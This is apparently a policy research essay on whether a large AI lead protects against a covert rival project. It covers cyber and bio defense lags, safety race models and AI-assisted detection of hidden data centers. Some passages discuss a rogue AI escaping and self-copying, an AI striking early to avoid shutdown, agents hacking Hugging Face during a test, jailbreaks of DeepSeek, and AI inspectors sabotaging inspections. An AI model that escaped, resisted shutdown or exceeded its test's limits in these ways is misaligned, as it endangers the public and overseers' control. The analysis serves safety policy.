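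Many organisations also never install the corrections. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) stresses that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defence. The leading technology companies do, but others may not. In the third row of the table, the defender finds 90 flaws and the attacker finds 18. The attacker can use about two of those 18 against an organisation that has installed every correction, but all of them against one that has installed none. The governments behind a sanctioned project could reduce this danger without a better AI by paying for hospitals and water companies to update their systems.

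### When the defence takes longer than the lag

Biological defences take longer because somebody has to test, manufacture and distribute them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good AI for predicting proteins could easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker AI had helped to design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

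Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest what makes defending against them difficult. A vaccine usually protects against one pathogen or a few related ones, so an attacker can choose a different one. Masks and clean indoor air work against many airborne pathogens at once, so they come closer to protecting every weak point, but a great many people and buildings would need them.

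Suppose that a covert project reaches a dangerous level of biological capability 18 months after the leader, and that a defence takes 30 months to develop and deploy. If the leader starts work on the day its own AI reaches that level, the covert project has the capability for 12 months before the defence is ready. In general,

exposed time = delay before work starts + time to deploy − lag

and the exposed time is zero if the result is negative. All the figures in this table are illustrative.

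| Case | Delay before work starts | Months to deploy | Lag in months | Months exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader starts at once | 0 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Leader takes six months to recognise the danger | 6 | 30 | 18 | 18 |
| Better AI speeds up deployment | 0 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Covert project steals the leader's model immediately | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Leader starts a year early | −12 | 30 | 18 | 0 |

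After the leader passes the dangerous level of capability, further progress helps only if it makes the defence quicker or better. The leader could be ten times as capable by the time the covert project reaches that level, and people would still be unprotected if the factories needed for the defence weren't finished. Starting to build the defence early is more dependable, but the leader then has to guess which threats are coming.

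*AI 2040* estimates that the covert project reaches the level of top human experts about eight years after the lawful projects, which leaves plenty of time to build a defence that takes 30 months. But an AI might be able to help with a pathogen long before it reached that level, perhaps before any agreement began. In that case, the lag that matters would be the one between the two countries' ordinary companies. That lag was measured at four to nine months in 2026, which would leave 21 to 26 months of exposure before the defence was ready.

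Exposure doesn't mean an attack will happen. A government has good reason not to release a pathogen that could kill its own people, so the greater risk may be that terrorists obtain the covert AI or that the project loses control of it. Pilz and colleagues also suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures could stop a terrorist group that had the knowledge but no laboratory, though probably not a state with its own laboratories.

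OpenAI is offering its models to organisations that work on biological defence. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI says it expects these partnerships to help generate evidence about how much advanced AI can strengthen that defence. So far, there is little evidence for any particular estimate of how much AI could shorten the 30 months.

### Could a stronger AI contain a rogue one?

A project far behind might take more risks with safety to catch up. If its AI escaped and began copying itself onto other computers, the sanctioned project would have better AI and far more compute to run it on. In the covert branch of *AI 2040*, an escaped AI that took over the hidden chips and another 1 percent of the world's chips would have only about 1.25 percent of the total. The sanctioned project would also have known for some time what an AI at that level can do, and could have practised against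 copies of its own older models.

A weaker AI might also act too soon. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that an AI that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it may accept poor odds of success, or overestimate its chances. Such an attempt would be easier to defeat than one by a more patient AI, and would warn everyone else. But it could still do harm, because the AI might use a pathogen, and the leader couldn't stop an epidemic by containing the AI.

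The escaped AI could also spread widely before anyone recognised it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack. About a week later in the game, RAND told them that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through digital infrastructure worldwide. The organisers chose that delay, so it isn't evidence of how long identification would really take. But the players found they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response, and a covert project would have a strong reason to conceal that the AI was its own.

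The defender would also have to obey rules that the escaped AI could ignore. The AI could break into any computer within reach, while the defender would need permission from owners and governments. Pilz and colleagues note that AI defences might need direct access to sensitive networks and authority to act without waiting for a human decision, which creates new risks. The leader would have to trust its AI enough to give it that authority. If advanced AI is hard to control, the leader may be unable to use its best systems, even though they are much stronger than the one that escaped.

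Steven Byrnes, who expects small groups to discover better learning methods, is pessimistic for similar reasons. According to a summary of his *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), well-behaved AIs would often fail to stop dangerous ones, because attacking is easier than defending, people wouldn't trust the good AIs enough, and resources are limited. He doubts that better cybersecurity or a more resilient society would solve this. The remaining options he considers are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building human-level AI, or relying on friendly AIs that people could no longer correct.

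In a preliminary paper for RAND, Vermeer examined three ways the United States could act alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that had spread around the world. It could explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, shut down the global internet, or release specialised AI to attack the rogue one. All three might fail and could do serious collateral damage. Only the specialised AI would use a lead in AI, and the leader would have to build and test it before the rogue AI escaped.

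## Do projects that fall far behind neglect safety?

An AI is more likely to escape if its makers have skimped on precautions, and a project that is losing has an obvious reason to skimp. If losing projects usually do, a larger lead could make the leader safer and a covert project more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, a close race makes the winner careless, but the model is much less informative about a team that is far behind.

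### How a lead makes the leader safer

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, ranging from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

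Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning like that is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e

so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than e. With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can afford complete safety. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is almost 88 percent.

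Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that know no one's, including their own. In a two-team race, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/(1 + e), where e is enmity, so the weakest teams take the biggest risks. Teams that know no one's capability all choose the same safety level. With an enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 38 percent chance of disaster when teams know no one's capability, 63 percent when each knows only its own, and 59 percent when all capabilities are public. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead, the chances are 0, 27 and 35 percent, which makes public knowledge the most dangerous case.

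### What the laggard does

When capabilities are public, the laggard in this model always loses, so only the winner's precautions matter. A covert project's precautions matter too, because it may continue after the leader has finished. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model and derives the laggard's choice. If the better performer always wins, the laggard's safety is 1 − e times the leader's. At that level, the laggard values winning no more than letting the leader win.

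They also allowed for luck, so that the weaker performer sometimes wins. How reliably the better one wins is the decisiveness of the race, m. From their payoffs, the laggard's safety works out as

(1 − e)s + 1/(mp)

where s is the leader's safety and p is the leader's chance of winning. The next table solves their equations for an enmity of 0.8. The columns with luck use a decisiveness of 10, which they treat as high.

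| Lead | Leader's safety, no luck | Laggard's safety, no luck | Leader's safety, with luck | Laggard's safety, with luck | Laggard's chance of winning, with luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 41% |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 22% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 12% |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03% |

As the lead grows, the leader becomes completely safe, but the laggard's safety stays at 0.2 or 0.3 because of its enmity toward the leader. If the laggard's government thought a foreign victory was as bad as a disaster, the laggard's safety would be zero in the version of the model without luck, however large the lead.

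We shouldn't rely too heavily on the bottom row, though, because a laggard with a 0.03 percent chance of winning loses almost nothing by choosing a different level of safety. Taking part also costs nothing in the model, whereas a real government could close the project and save the money.

In another version, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. This version is closer to the case of a covert project that keeps going after the leader has won.

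*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that the same safety research protects every firm, which is much more favorable to the argument that a large lead makes rivals harmless. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. In one equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races, while the leader may pause to let safety research catch up. The follower's racing does no harm as long as it stays behind. But a covert project that lacked the leader's safety knowledge could risk disaster at a level of capability the leader had handled safely years before.

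### Giving up or gambling

Economists have studied laggards in research races since the 1980s, and their models support two opposite predictions. One is the discouragement effect, in which a competitor that falls far enough behind stops trying because more effort would cost money and hardly change the result. This prediction is most convincing when everyone can see the gap, only the winner is rewarded, and there is no shortcut for catching up.

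The other prediction is that a project that is far behind will gamble. If steady work means certain defeat, the project is better off with a method that usually fails but sometimes works very well, as long as the method has a real chance of closing the gap and losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a model in which a state that is behind may either take risks or wait. Two states learn about a dangerous technology over time, and each must decide whether to use what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if its present technology has little chance of winning, but uses that technology if enmity is high and it has a good enough chance. The risk of disaster can therefore rise as a laggard with little chance of winning becomes more capable, then fall again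 if it catches up and can compete without using technology it understands so poorly.

A government that hides an AI project from inspectors probably has high enmity toward its rivals, and it has already paid for the chips. The remaining question is whether its weaker AI could gain it anything. If it wants to dominate the world, being eight years behind, as in *AI 2040*, should discourage it. But it may only want a deterrent, or insurance in case the agreement collapses. It can get either from far behind, so the size of the lead gives it little reason to stop. It also doesn't need to rush to beat the leader, though fear of discovery could still make it rush.

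### When the laggard doesn't know its position

Armstrong and colleagues gave both teams the same kind of information, but a covert project and a sanctioned project would know different things. Under Plan A, the sanctioned project would publish almost all its research, so the covert project could measure its own lag fairly well. The sanctioned project might not know that it had a rival at all. If the sanctioned project kept its best systems secret instead, the covert project would have to guess how far behind it was.

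A government can become reckless if it misjudges how far ahead a rival is. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the American response to Soviet missiles in the late 1950s as an example. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about a large arsenal that he didn't have, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could, then learned in 1961 that it had about 40 to the Soviet Union's four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think a credible demonstration of a real lead might have prevented the race. The example is weaker than it looks because it concerns a hurried build-up rather than careless engineering, and because the United States had the resources to catch up, unlike a project with a few hidden chips.

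Whether the leader should show its lead depends on the race. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, open information is safer than private information when luck matters a good deal, but more dangerous once decisiveness (how little luck matters) rises above 6. Openness helps if it reveals a wide gap but does harm if the gap is narrow, so a sanctioned project that is years ahead has a reason to prove it. That proof wouldn't reassure a government that suspects other countries of running covert projects too, because its closest rival might be one of those hidden projects.

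### People in a laboratory race

There is little direct evidence on how people behave when they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people and had them choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

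The researchers predicted in advance that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis, in which players who were ahead chose the unsafe option less often. This effect is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis includes each player's first choice, and is not significant (p = 0.113) when it doesn't. The estimate is for pairs who had both just played safe. For a player who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the coefficients imply a slight effect in the opposite direction.

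The experiment gives stronger evidence that players copied their opponents. A player whose opponent had just made an unsafe choice had 80 to 90 percent higher odds of making one too. If governments behave similarly, a visibly careful leader might make its rivals more careful. But the players were only a few steps apart, so the experiment doesn't show what a project ten years behind would do.

### Mayak

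The Soviet plutonium plant at Mayak, in the southern Urals, is a historical example of a secret project rushing to catch up. Its first reactor started in June 1948, and the plant supplied the plutonium for the August 1949 bomb test. In the worst early years, some groups of workers received an average of about one sievert of radiation a year, roughly 50 times today's usual limit. The plant dumped radioactive waste into the Techa River, which villagers downstream used for drinking water. In 1957 a waste tank exploded after its cooling system failed, and the Soviet government did not publicly admit the explosion until 1989.

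The United States also polluted heavily, even though it was ahead in the race. In December 1949, its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive iodine in an experiment connected with detecting Soviet plants. The historian Kate Brown estimates in *Plutopia* (2013) that Hanford and Mayak each released at least 200 million curies of radioactivity over about four decades. Mayak's tank exploded eight years after the Soviet Union had its bomb, so the rush to catch up can't fully explain the explosion. Mayak also belonged to a police state that used prisoners as labour and could punish anyone who complained.

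A project that is ahead but doesn't know it can neglect safety as much as one that is behind. The Soviet biological weapons program was secret but not behind, since the United States had given up its own offensive program years before anthrax escaped from a Soviet laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people in the city. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists said they had put performance before safety because they feared an American program would catch up. Scientists in the wartime American bomb project said the same about Germany, which was in fact far behind.

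Secret projects aren't always rushed. South Africa put secrecy ahead of speed in its nuclear program, assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. A government that prioritizes secrecy has a selfish reason to avoid accidents, because a bad one could expose the project.

### Leading and lagging AI companies

Published safety comparisons of AI companies favour the leaders. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger control of AI, published its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts graded companies. The panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

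These grades partly measure disclosure, since the panel relied on public documents and a questionnaire that companies could ignore. Chinese companies also publish under different laws and customs. Rank doesn't explain the grades very well, because xAI had one of the world's largest data centers and models close to the frontier, and Meta had plenty of money. Founders' beliefs may matter more, or the leading companies may attract more people who want to work on safety.

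In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek and American models. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. But this measures protection against misuse by customers, and a covert project has no customers. Its makers need to know whether they can control the AI, and a model that refuses malicious requests may still be hard to control. The center also works for a government that competes with China, so it may not be impartial.

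Neither comparison includes a project that is far behind. These companies were within months of the frontier, sold their products openly and expected to stay in business.

### What secrecy takes away

Leading developers have safety failures too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skill. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. According to an outside investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks.

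So being ahead had not made OpenAI's tests safe. But the company learned of its mistake partly because the victim went public, and outsiders then investigated and published their findings. If the agents had belonged to a covert project, its managers would have had strong reasons to deny everything, and no outsider could have inspected their records, so other developers would have learned nothing from the failure.

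A covert project would also struggle to find people who could spot such problems in advance. Few researchers specialise in controlling advanced AI, and a government might want its specialists to work on capability instead. Outside evaluators are useful partly because they can report bad news without risking their careers. A secret project would have to give evaluators inside its own security service the same independence.

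These handicaps would remain even if the lead were small, so they are an argument against any covert project, not only one that is far behind. A larger lead has one advantage, which is that by the time the covert project reaches a given capability, the leader has had years to discover and publish what goes wrong at that level.

### Giving safety methods away

A leader could therefore offer its safety methods to everyone, including projects it can't see. Plan A would do this by publishing research. In Gan's model, the danger falls a great deal if the follower adopts even half of the leader's safety progress. But Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, and doesn't show that being behind causes this neglect.

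A covert project would have good reason to adopt safety methods that slow it down only a little, because it wouldn't want its AI to deceive it or escape, and many safety methods also make an AI more reliable. For the covert project in the earlier illustration, which needs 14 years, moving 5 percent of its chips from capability research to safety would add about four months under the square-root rule. That is a short delay for a government that has already waited so long. Moving 25 percent would add more than two years, and a project that feared discovery might refuse.

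A covert project may find safety methods harder to use than to obtain. A technique developed for the sanctioned project's models might need a lot of work to suit a different system, and the covert team couldn't ask the inventors for help. The team would also have to believe that its rival's advice was honest.

Better safety methods can increase the danger. When a technology becomes somewhat less risky to use, a state that was holding back may decide to use it. In a low-enmity example from Stafford and colleagues, both states always use their most powerful technology if each attempt carries less than about a 17 percent risk of disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back until it catches up. Above 20 percent, neither state uses its most powerful version, even after the laggard has caught up. Cutting the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make the race more dangerous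 overall, even though each attempt would be safer. At high enmity, states are more likely to use the technology already, so safer methods are more likely to reduce the overall risk. A covert project probably involves high enmity, which strengthens the case for sharing safety methods.

The leader could also offer a trade. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which a laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When being first is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap is neither too large nor too small, so a huge lead may make it impossible. A government could also take the discoveries and run a covert project anyway.

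Gan considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same amount of safety research. Over a 36-month pause, this requirement cuts the chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 percent if the first country to finish ends the danger from both. He assumes a country that breaks the agreement goes back to its own weaker safety program. This may be slightly too pessimistic, since its researchers would still remember what they had learned.

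### Spending the lead

A lead lets a project be careful but doesn't guarantee that it will be. In Gan's model, a leader that uses up its lead on a 12-month pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent if it spends the pause on safety research, but only to 71 percent if it gives all its compute to customers.

The leader can also give up revenue to improve safety. If it keeps racing but moves compute from customers to safety until safety has a quarter of the total, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent and the leader keeps its lead. A sanctioned project backed by governments might find this easier than a company that needs the revenue.

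These figures again assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other. If the follower's project continues to completion, the risk is still 99 percent after the shift of compute away from customers, because the leader's precautions make only its own AI safer.

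## Could advanced AI find a covert training project?

Advanced AI could help inspectors search for a covert project, because it can go through far more images, records and messages than human analysts. But somebody has to collect that material first, and how much evidence a covert project leaves depends on its size and how many people know about it.

### What a training project leaves behind

The table lists the main traces of a large project. Few results are public, so the middle column mostly describes what AI should be able to do.

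| Trace | What AI could add | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Joining sales, customs and shipping records to follow chips from the factory | Smugglers forge or omit records, and older chips may have none |
| Power and heat | Picking out large, steady loads in meter readings and infrared images | Ordinary data centers look similar, and small sites use little power |
| Construction | Comparing satellite images over time to spot new cooling equipment or power lines | A project may use existing or underground buildings |
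| Staff who vanish from public work | Noticing when several specialists stop publishing at about the same time | People stop publishing for many innocent reasons |
| Network traffic | Spotting regular exchanges of data between sites, even if the content is encrypted | A government may own the lines, and newer training methods exchange less data |
| Money | Matching payments to chip rentals, hiring and building work | Governments have secret budgets, and documents can be false |
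| People who talk | Translating and searching messages, and checking tips against other records | Few people may know, and some tips are false |

A large data center's heat is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU*, a July 2026 survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents produces about 10 megawatts of heat, which it must release through cooling towers or large chillers. Satellites can photograph these without the host government's permission. Smaller sites are harder to spot. A program that a researcher named Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images missed four, all with a capacity below 10 megawatts. Drones and aircraft take much sharper pictures, but flying them over another country requires either permission or secrecy.

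A government could divide its chips among many small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, roughly that of 5,500 American homes. The covert project in *AI 2040* has 500,000 H100-equivalents. If they were all H100s, they would need 600 megawatts, or 100 sites of 6 megawatts each. The *Mechanisms* paper also notes that the work chips can do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. With chips four years more advanced, the project would need only about 90 megawatts, or 15 such sites.

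The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories matter for AI chips, while more than 80 percent of data center power in 2024 went to other kinds of computing. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, the estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips doesn't depend on unusual AI either.

Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to come up with about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so reaching the frontier eventually requires more chips, which makes a project easier to detect.

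Outsiders might also notice a covert AI when its owners use it. If a country's factories or armed forces improved suddenly, other governments would ask why. But a project could use its AI only for hacking and AI research, which are much harder to see from outside.

### How many people have to keep the secret?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's paper on its Gemini models. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something about such a project, such as builders, maintenance staff and suppliers.

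The number of indispensable experts may be much smaller. If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, a draft treaty article, cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute to develop a frontier model. *Article IX* suggests monitoring where former AI researchers live and work. Analysts would hardly need advanced AI to notice that ten people from such a small group had disappeared. But a government could train less famous people instead, and Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many researchers matter. AI would be more useful for tracking a group that large.

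The size of a project also affects how likely somebody is to talk. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 0.1 percent chance of exposing it in any year, independently of the others. If 500 people know, the chance that somebody exposes it within five years is 92 percent. If 50 people know, it is 22 percent. A government can choose loyal people and watch them closely, so the real chances could be much lower. Automation could still make a covert project harder to find, because an AI that replaced nine tenths of the staff would leave far fewer people who could expose it.

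### What the verification catalogs recommend

Scher lists 28 ways to check that nobody is doing forbidden AI research. Eight deal with covert projects, and none of those eight requires advanced AI. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering to work best. An agreement could pay informants and promise their families asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects.

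International inspectors could also inspect suspected sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand an inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No country has ever used this right, so it is unclear how well it would work against a major power.

Most of the uses for AI in Scher's catalog involve organisations that have already declared themselves to inspectors. For example, AI would read their code for forbidden methods or check what their models are doing. He considers secret data centers the hardest problem, especially once AI can do research without human experts.

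Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The hardware layers mostly check chips that inspectors know about, though tracking each chip from the factory onward would also make chips harder to divert. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, but nobody knows how reliable they would be.

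They treat satellite images, financial audits and public information only as supplements, because a determined government could defeat each of them. But hiding from one method can increase exposure to another. For instance, satellites couldn't see a data center under the sea, but few companies know how to build one, and their employees might talk. AI could be good at combining weak evidence of this kind.

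### What intelligence agencies have shown

Intelligence agencies already use AI, but they have published little about how well it works. In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had produced its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). He expected AI assistants in all its analysis systems within two years. The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year, including some for translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, later said that the agency could not wait for a risk-free way to adopt new technology, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*. In these statements,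 the CIA did not say whether AI had found anything that analysts would have missed.

The search for mobile nuclear missiles is a closer comparison. DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, reproduces the opening of a 2018 press report on a secret American program that used AI to help predict missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. The report said few details were public and gave no results that would let outsiders judge the program.

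In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites using deep convolutional neural networks*, Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017) searched satellite images of about 90,000 square kilometers of southeastern China for fixed missile sites. Using a neural network to pick out likely places cut the search from about 60 hours to 42 minutes, with about the same accuracy as an unaided human search, roughly 90 percent. These missile sites have a distinctive layout that is visible from above, whereas a covert data center might look like any warehouse.

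American analysts had good evidence about the Soviet bomb but misjudged it, so faster searching would not have corrected their estimates. An AI might have weighed that evidence better, or it might have learned the analysts' mistaken assumptions from their reports.

### A million sites and five hidden ones

Searching for something very rare produces mostly false alarms, even with an excellent detector. Suppose an AI screens images of a million industrial buildings, five of which contain hidden AI chips. It flags 99 percent of the buildings with hidden chips and 0.1 percent of the others. On average, it correctly flags 4.95 buildings and wrongly flags about 1,000, so a flagged building has only about a 0.5 percent chance of containing hidden chips.

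Bayes' rule gives the general relationship:

odds after the flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-alarm rate)

Sensitivity is the share of hidden sites that the AI flags. The odds that a site is hidden start at about 1 to 200,000, and the AI's flag multiplies them by 990, to about 1 to 200. A flag from a second source multiplies them again, as long as that source's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The next table assumes that electricity records would flag 90 percent of hidden sites and 1 percent of innocent ones, and that a search of staff and financial records would flag 80 percent of hidden sites and 2 percent of innocent ones.

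| Evidence against a site | Hidden sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 4.95 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Images and electricity | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| Images, electricity, and staff or money | 3.6 | 0.2 | 95% |

The second source is less accurate than the first but removes 99 percent of the false alarms. But requiring every source to agree also misses some of the hidden sites, so inspectors who can visit sites freely may prefer to check everything that the images flag. Fifty teams each visiting one site a week would check 1,000 sites in 20 weeks, which spies could hardly do in a hostile country.

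Independence is hard to achieve. Ordinary data centers have large cooling systems and use power steadily, so they could trigger both of the first two alarms. If half of the 1,000 false alarms were ordinary data centers and the electricity records flagged all of them, about 505 innocent sites would remain. The chance a flagged site was real would be less than 1 percent, compared with 31 percent if the sources were independent.

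The assumed sensitivity of 99 percent is also generous. Developers can test a detector only on sites they know about, and most of those sites aren't hidden. The five hidden sites probably belong to one project that conceals them all the same way, so a detector that misses one may miss the rest.

A better AI would help most by reducing false alarms. Raising the sensitivity from 99 to 100 percent hardly changes these results, but reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold leaves only 100 innocent sites to check. No AI can do this if the images of hidden and innocent sites are the same, because the fraction in Bayes' rule is then 1 and the odds don't change.

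### Fakes and noise

A government running a covert project can use AI too, both to produce false records and to watch its own staff more closely. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) argues that AI will make human spies more important for this reason. Mulligan is a former CIA officer, and the agency's journal published his article.

In one of Mulligan's examples, a country produces ten fake phone calls for every real one worth hearing. An eavesdropper who couldn't tell them apart and believed one at random would be wrong ten times out of eleven. A human source might know which calls were real, even without knowing what was said, and the eavesdropper could then listen to those. Mulligan also expects human sources to know things that never reach a computer network, such as what a country's leaders intend.

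But AI also helps dishonest informants. Someone who wants money from a foreign intelligence service can use it to invent a plausible job and a steady supply of secrets, and to forge documents and photographs that support them. A whistleblower program would have the same problem, since it has to accept tips from strangers and a government could send it false ones.

Meeting real sources will also get harder. Security services can use cameras and face recognition to follow suspected spies, and AI can search the recordings for unusual behaviour. Mulligan thinks this surveillance has limits, because even a very good system can't tell whether a paper cup on the ground is litter or contains a message. But security services could still check every cup that a known foreign intelligence officer drops.

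Mulligan argues persuasively that human sources can expose fakes that technical collection would miss. But he is writing about what intelligence officers should do, and doesn't measure how often human sources succeed. He also accepts that human sources become less valuable overall if fewer people have access to secrets, which could well happen in a covert project whose AI does most of the research.

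A better AI might expose a covert training project by finding contradictions in its cover story, because a false explanation for a building must fit everything else that is known about it. If a government claims that a building is a refrigerated warehouse, food has to be delivered there. People would take a very long time to check thousands of such claims against shipping, employment and power records. The AI would have an advantage if it was better at finding contradictions than the covert project's AI was at avoiding them, and if the suspected government did not control all of the records.

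### Lie detectors

A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful, but none exists. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, though Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Mulligan cites a 2025 AI system that distinguished liars from truthful people with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory by analysing their faces, eyes and head movements, but he expects it to do worse in practice.

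Even 98 percent accuracy would leave many false alarms. Suppose that inspectors interview 10,000 researchers, ten of whom are hiding a covert project, and that the system is right 98 percent of the time about both groups. It catches all or nearly all of the ten but also accuses about 200 innocent people, so only about one accused person in 21 is lying. The National Research Council gave a similar warning about polygraphs in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). In its example, a test that caught eight of ten spies among 10,000 employees also wrongly flagged almost 1,600 innocent people.

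Inspectors might still use lie-detection results to decide whom to investigate further, as Scher suggests. But governments could send officials who had never heard of the project and who would pass without lying. Scher favors more research on lie detection, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could easily abuse a working lie detector.

### AI inspectors that keep secrets

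Governments and companies may refuse inspections because they don't want foreigners to learn their secrets. An AI inspector could read a company's code and records, report only whether it had broken the rules, and then have its memory erased. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a rough estimate of one to four years for developing AI that can do this sort of work.

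Some of the supporting technology exists. Confidential Computing is a hardware feature that lets two parties run a program they have both approved on data they keep hidden from each other. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests. The pilot doesn't show that the technology would withstand a hostile state, because the parties were cooperating and Baker and colleagues have reason to think that attackers could break current versions.

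Both sides would also have to trust the AI. A company might trick it into approving forbidden work, or the AI might sabotage the inspection for reasons of its own. Its developers might have built in a way to copy secrets. Both sides would therefore need to be able to examine the AI, which would not be possible if it were a secret system belonging to the leading project.

An AI inspector could make a covert project's work harder, even though it can't enter undeclared buildings. Scher suggests reviewing large training runs at monitored data centers for new methods that nobody has reported. A covert project that invented a method on a few hidden chips would risk discovery if it then used the method on a large monitored cluster. If the technology became trustworthy, governments might also let an AI search tax or electricity records that they wouldn't give to a foreign inspector.

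### What needs a lead and what needs access

Most of these methods would work with AI that several countries already have, or with none at all. Tracking chips from the factory depends on access to manufacturers and their customers. Inspectors need permission to enter buildings, and whistleblowers need a safe way to contact them. Translation and image searches need capable AI, but that AI doesn't have to be better than the covert project's.

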